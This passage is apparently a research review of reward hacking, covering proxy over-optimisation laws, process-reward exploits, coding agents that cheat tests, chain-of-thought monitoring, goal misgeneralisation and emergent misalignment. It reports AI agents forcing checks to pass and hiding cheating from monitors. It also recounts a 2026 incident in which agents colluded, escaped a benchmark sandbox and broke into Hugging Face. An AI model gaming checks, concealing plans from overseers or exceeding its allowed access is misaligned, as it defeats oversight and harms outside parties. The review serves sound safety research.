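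They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To track how far each method had moved from the initial language model, they used the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as its square root, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

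best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Each method has its own values, which also depend on the reward model. As an illustration, let α be 1 and β be 0.4 in the second formula:

| Distance d | Gold score R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 0 |

The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), or about 4.5. By a distance of 12.2, the language model has lost everything it gained, although its proxy score has kept rising.

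Larger reward models and more data gave better results. With reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, so larger models helped by lowering β. In the illustration, lowering β to 0.3 would move the peak to a distance of about 10.3 and raise its height to about 3.1.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite.

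Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy score is real. The gold score therefore rises half as fast as the proxy score but doesn't fall. A fall requires some other kind of error, such as a proxy that becomes less accurate on unusual responses.

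Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was similar. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' results, but a fivefold difference in size may have been too small to reveal an abrupt change. Pan and colleagues also didn't compare agents at equal distances from a starting policy.

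*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement-learning formula to direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score and found that the formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length, which models often exploit, didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

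### Staying close to a trusted policy

If a proxy is reliable only in familiar situations, a designer can penalise the agent for moving away from a reference policy whose behaviour is already acceptable. Gao and colleagues tested such a penalty on a language model, using KL divergence to measure distance, and found that it acted like early stopping. The model stayed closer to its starting point, but its gold score at any given distance was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

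Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, obtained a stronger result with a different penalty. They start from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if its optimal policy has a lower true return than the reference policy, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their definition. Under this definition, a harmless difference in ranking no longer counts as hacking.

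Their penalty compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, whereas the usual penalty compares only action probabilities. The difference matters if one unusual action has lasting effects. For example, a boat might turn into the lagoon once and then steer towards nearby targets just as the reference policy would. The usual penalty would reflect little more than the turn, while theirs would reflect all the time the boat spends in the lagoon.

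Laidlaw and colleagues measure the difference in visits with the χ² divergence, which squares the change in each visit frequency, divides the square by the reference policy's frequency and adds up the results. If the boat raises its share of time in the lagoon from 1% to 50%, that change contributes 0.49² ÷ 0.01, or about 24. The corresponding term in the KL divergence is about 2.

They prove that optimising the proxy with this penalty can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. A short calculation shows why. Let ρ be the correlation between the two rewards, and measure each reward in standard deviations over the situations that the reference policy visits. The part of the true reward that the proxy doesn't predict can fall only as far as the change in visits allows, so

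true gain ≥ ρ × proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² divergence of 1.44, the true gain is at least 0.8 − 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.08. If the agent needs a divergence of 4 to get the same proxy gain, the lower bound is −0.4, which no longer guarantees a true gain.

In every test, including those in environments from Pan and colleagues, penalising differences in visits led to a higher true reward than penalising differences in action probabilities. The χ² version was also less sensitive to the strength of the penalty than a KL version. Laidlaw and colleagues have to estimate the difference in visits with another neural network, so the proof's guarantee doesn't fully apply to the trained agent.

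The guarantee also depends on the reference policy. Improving on a defender that acts at random is a low standard, and a strong penalty for deviating from a mediocre defender may rule out a much better one. A security team would need a defender it already trusts, perhaps a scripted one. It would also need evidence about the true objective to estimate the correlation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* instead uses feedback to correct the proxy. It proves, under its assumptions, that the optimal policy for the corrected reward does at least as well as the reference policy.

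### Is a well-correlated proxy good enough?

Many designers would reply that an imperfect proxy usually works if nobody optimises it too hard. OpenAI says proxies often work well, and Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that people had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. The true reward did not fall in about four fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, and Gao and colleagues' language models improved before they got worse. A designer who insisted on an unhackable proxy could hardly ever train anything.

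However, a high correlation doesn't show how much optimisation is safe. In most of Pan and colleagues' tasks, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, yet reward hacking still occurred. The correlation describes policies already sampled, but training searches for unusual policies with high proxy returns. For example, average speed and commute time may agree almost perfectly on a highway where every car merges, but this doesn't show whether they would still agree if a car stayed on the ramp.

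The designer also has to know when to stop optimising, because the proxy return can keep rising after the true return has peaked. Finding the peak requires an independent measure of the true objective. Bates and colleagues used a direct count of compromised hosts, but even that count is incomplete.

An abrupt fall in performance on the true objective is harder to anticipate than a gradual one, because results from smaller networks or earlier in training may show no sign of it. Pan and colleagues propose comparing each new policy with a trusted one and flagging unusual behaviour. The detector has to distinguish a harmful new strategy from an improvement, but it doesn't need a complete measure of the true objective.

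## Reward exploitation by language-model agents

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When developers train it by reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state, each token is an action, and the reward usually arrives only when the response is complete. A program can grade a mathematics answer by comparing it with the known answer, and automated tests can grade code by running it. If no program can check the result, developers use a learned reward model like the ones Gao and colleagues studied.

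Grading only the outcome gives a sparse reward. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) had a model write eight responses to each mathematics problem. They scored a correct response 1 and a wrong one 0, then compared each score with the average of the other seven. If two of the eight are correct, each correct response scores 0.86 above the average of the others and each wrong one 0.29 below it, so training makes the model more likely to write responses like the correct ones. If all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

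### Rewards for length, format, style and steps

Developers can add several kinds of shaping to the outcome reward, including a length penalty. Like the penalty for restoring a machine in CAGE 2, it determines how much benefit an action must bring to be worthwhile. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001. Another 2,000 tokens of working then increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points.

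A format bonus rewards the model for putting its answer in the place the grader checks. If the bonus is 0.2, a correct answer earns 1, and the model can solve one problem in ten, it can get twice as much reward from the format as from correct answers. The bonus needn't change the best policy, because a correct answer can also have the right format, but it affects what the model learns first. Cheng and colleagues used no format bonus.

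Rewards for style can have odd side effects. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a reward model that OpenAI built to encourage a "nerdy" personality. It gave higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and models trained on those scores learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of these models' responses to train new models, which learned to do the same.

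A designer can also reward the steps of a solution, and potential-based shaping works here too. Suppose the potential is the estimated chance that the solution will end in a correct answer, and it goes from 0.3 at the start to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 over three steps. Without discounting, the steps earn 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5, and setting the potential to zero at the end subtracts 0.9. These rewards total −0.3 for any response to this problem, so the model can't gain by adding steps that only look promising.

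### Step scores that add up

Cheng and colleagues studied a different kind of step reward, which comes from a process reward model, a neural network that scores each step of a solution. They trained theirs on solutions in which people had marked every step as right or wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up these scores, so a response can get a higher total by including more steps that look good.

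In one response from training, a model took three steps of preliminary thinking and six of working, and reached a wrong answer. The thinking steps scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and the working steps scored 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. The scores add up to 2.54, which is high for a wrong solution, but the thinking steps alone add up to 2.71. The model would have earned more by stopping before it tried to solve the problem, and models trained on summed scores learned to do that.

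Training on the sum collapsed at step 25, even with added rewards for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems. By step 80, the models averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training.

Their remedy is to value a response by its worst step. They do this by rescaling each score r before the usual sum:

r* = r × e^(−r/T) ÷ (sum of e^(−r/T) over all steps)

At the paper's setting of T = 0.1, a step that scores −0.5 gets over a million times the weight of one that scores 0.9. The weighted sum is almost exactly the lowest score, so extra good steps add almost nothing. Unlike potential-based shaping, this weighting deliberately changes which responses are best. That makes sense for mathematics, where correct steps can't make up for an error.

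These are the average scores for the main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at its best saved point in each run:

| Reward used in training | Average on five tests |
|---|---|
| No training | 39.5% |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3% |
| Worst step only | 49.3% |
| Worst step, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Training with step scores needed about 30% as many steps as training on final answers to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests. The combined reward's 5-point lead is less certain, because most of it comes from one test, AMC23, where the score was 82.5% compared with 60%. Without that test, the averages are 46.0% and 45.3%. On the two other models in the study, however, the combined reward leads by more than 3 points even without AMC23.

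Choosing the best checkpoint also hides what happened later in training. In every experiment that used only step scores, the model eventually learned a new exploit. In the main run this happened at training step 270, when the step scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing at all. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because its score for a step does not depend on whether anything follows.

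The nine-step response shows why using the minimum doesn't prevent this. Its worst step scored −0.70, while the worst of its three thinking steps scored 0.75, so a model can still earn a higher reward by stopping early than by making a flawed attempt. Using known answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable, probably because an empty reply can't match an answer.

The baseline subtracted from scores during training can also create an exploit. In one version of their method, Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average step score from each step's score. Responses with more steps therefore lost more, so the model learned to write its whole solution as one step, leaving no separate steps to score.

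Checking the final answer can also reward unwanted behavior. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores in a run that combined them with answer checking, training collapsed at step 365. Long, highly repetitive responses had started to end in correct answers, and the answer checker rewarded them. Within five updates, the model had learned to repeat itself. Giving a reward of zero to responses flagged by a repetition detector didn't help much, because the model began producing kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

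### Coding agents that pass tests without solving the task

A test suite checks only a sample of what a program should do, so it is a proxy in the sense that Skalse and colleagues defined. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied coding models that exploited incomplete tests during training. These models write a chain of thought, which is working text they produce before acting, and some of it explicitly described the exploits. In one excerpt that Rogero reproduces, a model wrote a plan to make a checking function always report success.

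Having a second model read an agent's chain of thought and penalise any plan to cheat can teach the agent to hide the plan. Suppose that passing the tests earns 1, that a cheat always passes, that an honest attempt passes 30% of the time, and that the penalty for a detected cheat is 1. Honest work then has an expected reward of 0.3, and cheating has an expected reward of 1 − p, where p is the chance of detection. Cheating earns less than honest work at p = 0.9, where its expected reward is 0.1, but more at p = 0.4, where it is 0.6. Training can therefore raise the reward by making the agent more honest or by making its cheating harder to detect. According to Rogero, models trained with such monitors can learn to obscure their reasoning and continue to cheat.

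METR, a research organisation that tests what advanced AI models can do, recommends in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) using the monitor to find exploits and then repairing the grader, instead of punishing the model. Repairing the grader removes the reward for an exploit whether or not the model reveals its plan. But someone has to find every exploit that matters, and a new one may appear after each repair. Rogero reports that when developers of the Qwen models blocked some commands that gave coding agents access to existing solutions, the agents tried other commands.

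METR found many exploits while testing o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The model's program looked up the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed and disabled the feature that made the timing accurate. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's two sets of tasks, and in roughly 30% of runs on the other, RE-Bench. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring program, although the tasks may also have been harder.

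Misunderstanding can't explain all of this. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics task was what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions were acceptable. METR also added instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times:

| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 19 |
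| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| The program will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

With 20 runs per version, the difference between 14 and 16 could easily be due to chance. The result comes from one task that seems to have been unusually tempting, so it doesn't show that instructions never work. People paid to attempt METR's tasks almost never cheated this way, but METR points out that they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

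Cheating can account for much of a benchmark score. According to Rogero, the software company Cursor used a model in June 2026 to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Pan and colleagues' experiments with larger networks might suggest that they do. Rogero lists two studies in which more capable models generally cheat more, with one developer's models as the exception in each, and a third in which they cheat less. More capable models can find more exploits, but they have less need for them on tasks they can solve.

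### Eleven hours or 270

METR's best-known measurement is the 50% time horizon. METR gives a model tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person takes, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a strategy that the task had ruled out. The estimate depends on what happens to those runs:

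| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The longest tasks matter most for measuring a strong model's ability because it completes nearly all the short ones. If the model cheats on long tasks and METR counts those runs as successes, few failures remain for estimating the limit of its ability. If METR discards those runs, it has no data for several of the most informative tasks, which explains the very wide interval.

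METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a result of 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this is close to the result for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. This method can underestimate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success overestimates how much the model can do legitimately. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

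OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change the post's conclusions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified software flaw and prove it did so by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. Agents from these tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained administrator-level control of part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

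METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them separate, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two investigations differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The agents could already produce the flags by a route the task did not allow, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. They hoped that data at Hugging Face would show how the scorer checked this.

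METR's account fits the circumstances better. Many of the agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible, so searching for legitimate solutions would have been of little use to them. They also put a lot of effort into altering the records they thought the scorer would read. A weakness of METR's evidence is that its investigators had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of them.

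The agents were trying to pass a check they wrongly thought was part of the scorer. OpenAI had not implemented it, so METR believes the scorer would have accepted the flags the agents already had. A designer who looked only for flaws in the actual scoring program would not have predicted the attack.

For network defence, the incident shows how far an agent may go when it can escape its environment. A defender that exploits the simulator in Yawning Titan or MiniCAGE harms nobody, but the agents in ExploitGym had working tools and were connected to real systems through shared internal software.

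### Faulty tests, unclear instructions or a learned tendency

METR points out that a model that cheats in an evaluation receives no reward for its score. The evaluation shows how the model behaves, but not what caused the behaviour. The model may have learned during training that exploits earn reward, or the test may have left it no legitimate way to succeed. It may also have interpreted the instructions differently from the people who wrote them.

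Faulty tests contributed to the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a given task from this group as any other task. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join in. An unsolvable task explains why an honest attempt fails, but not why an agent would cheat instead of reporting that the task was impossible.

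Unclear instructions explain less of the agents' behaviour in this case. METR found that the instructions plainly limited agents to the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. The agents discussed this limit at length and recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

Instructions can still have a large effect on how often models cheat. In OpenAI's preliminary tests after the incident, attempts to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the instructions and software that customers use. In METR's tests of o3, added instructions made almost no difference. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests involved different models, and OpenAI changed the whole setup while METR added a sentence or two. OpenAI's result also doesn't show that the tendency to cheat is gone, since it may return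 under other instructions.

The best comparison of models before and after training is in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026). It uses eight tests in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a unit test for a programming problem expects the wrong output, so the model can pass all the unit tests only by writing incorrect code, though it can also decline to submit anything. In another, the model has to complete a list of tasks, but the file for one of them is empty. The model can pass the check by inventing an answer in the right format.

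They ran these tests on four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model cheated more in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other trained models. On average, cheating rose by 301% on the coding tests, to about four times the earlier rate, and by 43% on the others. Much of the training had used coding problems, so one would expect this pattern if training caused the increase.

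Both models in a pair faced the same tests and instructions, so faulty tests or unclear wording alone can't explain the difference. Greater skill may explain some of it, since the untrained models sometimes made too little progress on the complicated tests to get a chance to cheat. The comparison also can't show whether the models had been rewarded for cheating during training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that ordinary practice at reasoning might have had the same effect.

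Letting a model abandon a task, or telling it not to use a particular exploit, reduced cheating substantially but did not end it. The amount of reasoning had a weaker effect. Every model tested at two reasoning levels cheated more overall at the higher one, but the error bars overlapped in three of six cases, and each model cheated less at the higher level in at least one test.

OpenAI has more direct evidence that training rewarded cheating. One agent in training had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward. OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that such cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. The research model had also trained while agents were already using shared software to exchange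 messages.

This makes a learned tendency the most likely explanation for much of what happened, with the impossible tasks as the trigger. It isn't proof, because models also become more skilled during training and can find more exploits even if they are no more inclined to look for them. A controlled test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the original graders and one with the known exploits repaired, and compare them on new tasks. OpenAI reports no such comparison for the models in the incident, and METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. Shortly before that investigation began, METR had called for independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforce such behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR acknowledged a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

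## The difference between the reward and what the agent learns to pursue

A shaping reward can change both which policy is optimal and what the trained agent pursues. A designer can often calculate the effect on the optimal policy before training, as with the checkpoint bonus. The effect on what the agent pursues is harder to predict, and the main way to find out is to watch the agent, preferably in an environment it hasn't trained in.

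The 1999 theorem covers only the optimal policy. Adding a potential-based reward leaves the best behaviour in the training environment unchanged, but many policies may share that behaviour and still act differently elsewhere. These policies earn the same reward in training because they differ only in situations that never come up there.

### What the reward does during training

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people too readily assume a trained agent pursues reward. His claim concerns algorithms such as PPO, which use the reward to adjust the policy during training but don't normally give it to the policy as an input. After training, a designer could delete the reward function and the network defenders would behave exactly as before.

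In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Training has not strengthened thoughts about the button, because they have never led to a press. The robot may later work out what the button does, but Turner sees no reason for it to start pressing the button, since that would change what the robot pursues and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

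He calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. The boat that circled for targets may have learned to pursue targets, points or reward, which always came together in its game, so its behaviour doesn't show whether such agents exist.

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks the goal. Some theorems guarantee that an algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but they require the agent to explore far more thoroughly than a real one could.

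*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. It clearly is for some. Sorg and colleagues' worm-hunting agents, for example, planned ahead and chose the moves with the highest predicted reward. Turner has since added a note that his essay addresses algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without such planning.

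Language models are a harder case because they are trained on text about rewards and tests before reinforcement learning begins. A model may already reason about what a grader will accept, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this effect. He also expected capable agents to care about reward to some extent, though less than about other things.

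Part of the dispute is over what "goal" means. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent steers towards from the measure of success it learns from. A reward is always a measure of success during training, but it takes an experiment to show whether the agent also steers towards it.

### How a bonus could become an aim

In the checkpoint task, going straight to the goal is still the best policy when there is a bonus of 1 at C. Every successful run passes through C, so an agent that pursues only the goal and one that pursues C and then the goal behave the same way in training. On a new map where C lies off the shortest route, the second agent would take a detour to C.

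The agent would pass through C before every success even without the bonus. But the bonus rewards it for reaching C even before it has ever found the goal, so it may learn to seek C first. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect agents to pick up substitutes for the goal that are easier to learn or give more frequent feedback. Designers choose shaping rewards for the same properties.

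A made-up example shows how this could go wrong in network defence. Suppose a defender loses 1 point per step for each host that is out of service, and gets a 0.5-point bonus for restoring a compromised host. Every attack puts a host out of service for at least one step, so the defender can't gain points overall by letting attackers in. In the training network, restoring a host brings it back immediately, and the defender learns to restore every compromised host as soon as it can.

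The defender then moves to a factory, where some controllers take ten steps to restart. If an attacker disables one of these, a backup takes over after four steps, so it is better to wait. Suppose the defender can see both times and has learned to allow for delays, so that ignorance can't explain a mistake. Without discounting, its options are worth:

| Action | No bonus | Bonus of 0.5 | Bonus of 7 |
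|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the backup | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Restore the controller | −10 | −9.5 | −3 |

With a bonus of 7, restoring the controller is the best action under the reward as written, so the designer has written a bad reward. With a bonus of 0.5, waiting is still better by 5.5 points, so a defender that restores the controller anyway isn't maximising even the shaped reward. It may have learned to seek restored hosts for their own sake, or to restore automatically after an alert.

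A defender trained without the bonus might make the same mistake, because restoring hosts would still increase its reward. To show that the bonus caused the mistake, researchers would have to train defenders with and without it and compare them in the factory. No published study appears to have varied a shaping reward in this way and then measured what the agents pursue in a new environment.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a related failure in a language model with 14 billion parameters that was being trained to fix software bugs. At first, all its attempts scored zero, so it had no reward to learn from. Partial credit for editing files, running tests and producing changes solved that problem, but the model then learned to do more of all three without fixing the bugs. It was still receiving the partial credit, so this doesn't show whether it would have continued without it.

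### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong aim from a correct reward. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent avoids obstacles and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end.

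An agent can fail in this way and still get the coin in most levels. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, so the small difference may reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and that more random levels reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) placed coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and the agent learned to find them anywhere.

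Variation may not help if the informative levels are too rare. An agent that ignores the coin on one level in a thousand loses almost no reward on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can keep the wrong goal when training only approximately maximises average reward. It proposes minimising the agent's worst expected regret instead, where regret is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. This rules out the problem in theory, because a rare level can count as much as a common one. In grid-world experiments, methods based on regret were more robust than random variation, although they didn't always find the ideal policy. For the factory defender, this would mean training on networks where restoring does harm, even if they are uncommon.

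In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent had to collect keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return. It had learned to pursue an unrewarded subgoal. This makes it more plausible that a rewarded subgoal could become an aim, but it also means that a study of shaping would need a comparison group trained without the bonus, because agents may pursue the subgoal anyway.

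Language models can make the same kind of mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The reward was accurate, but the model learned to choose answers by their position.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them a second time with another object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. After the second stage of training, agents still valued features of their first goal, even when those features played no part in the second goal.

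This could be a problem for methods that fade out a shaping reward, such as PIES, because a preference for the subgoal might outlast the bonus and appear only in a new environment. Brown and Young changed the goal rather than fading out a bonus, so their result suggests this could happen but doesn't demonstrate it.

It is also hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

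### When reward hacking spreads

Language models that learn to cheat on coding tasks may start to misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The best-known demonstration is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They told models about possible exploits, either in the prompt or through invented documents in earlier training, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the exploits worked. The models learned to cheat, and in other tests they also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned.

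*School of Reward Hacks* (2025) used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. According to Yudelson and Ivanov in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Taylor and colleagues trained models on example conversations in which an assistant exploits its grading, often on tasks unrelated to computers. The models then cheated on new and more realistic tasks, and some, but not all, also misbehaved in other ways. Models may not need many examples to start cheating. In *Countdown-Code*, contaminating 1% of the fine-tuning data was enough to teach models to cheat, and later reinforcement learning spread the cheating beyond the original kind of task.

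Attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result with openly available models have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, worked at the UK AI Security Institute and trained four models of different sizes. The models often learned to cheat, but how much they misbehaved elsewhere depended heavily on the test. These are some of the most misaligned runs:

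| Source of the exploits | Model | Average misalignment | General questions | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 1.2% | 27% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B | 12.8% | 2.5% | 65% |
| Both | Olmo 7B | 14.8% | 4.4% | 71% |

In the last test, the model works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by inventing a violation by a human colleague. A rate of 71% is alarming, but the model gave misaligned answers to only 4.4% of general questions, so it hadn't become malicious in every situation. Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models with the exploits disabled. The Olmo 7B comparison model also became more misaligned, which makes the 12.8% result less certain.

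Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating, and described the exploits in the prompt. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. They used only one model and one training environment, but trained the model five times in each condition.

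Yudelson and Ivanov found that learning to cheat on coding tasks led to almost no broader misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on varied coding tasks and let the models discover exploits themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and once learned to replace the test runner with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored about zero for misalignment on the six tests from the Anthropic study, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training.

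These models can become broadly misaligned, since both did when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them to imitate insecure code. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's invented documents taught its models to treat reward hacking as a single trait, perhaps one typical of a malicious character. But Jose and Stastny's main runs had no such documents and still produced misalignment. Their prompts did describe the exploits, so telling a model about them might matter. The evidence doesn't yet separate this possibility from differences in the models, the tasks or the amount of training.

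### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

If the spread from cheating to other misaligned behaviour depends on how the model interprets cheating, changing the instructions should change the result. Developers apply this idea in inoculation prompting by telling the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable. According to Jose and Stastny, this was the most reliable of the remedies MacDiarmid and colleagues tested. In Jose and Stastny's own experiment, inoculated models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never cheated.

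This is the best evidence here that the reward doesn't determine the learned objective by itself. Both groups trained on the same problems with the same reward and learned to cheat, but a few words in the training prompt made them behave differently elsewhere.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, offer a simple explanation of how this works. They assume that training pushes a behaviour to whatever level the reward favours, regardless of the prompt. Suppose the reward favours cheating on 90% of problems, and that before training a model cheats on 10% without permission and 80% with it. Training has to raise the rate by 80 points without permission but only 10 with it, so training with permission changes the model less. On this account, prompts that elicit more cheating before training should also leave less of it afterwards.

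Inoculation seems to tie misbehaviour to certain prompts without removing it. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that models inoculated while learning to write insecure code rarely misbehaved by default. But a prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back, and even an instruction about writing code did so to some extent.

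Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation prompts. The models trained with these prompts had the highest rates of misalignment on two measures. They trained only one model with each prompt, so this is weaker evidence than Jose and Stastny's repeated runs.

Permission to hack also worked less well when it came from earlier training. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. A model's statements about its values can therefore be a poor guide to how further training will change it.

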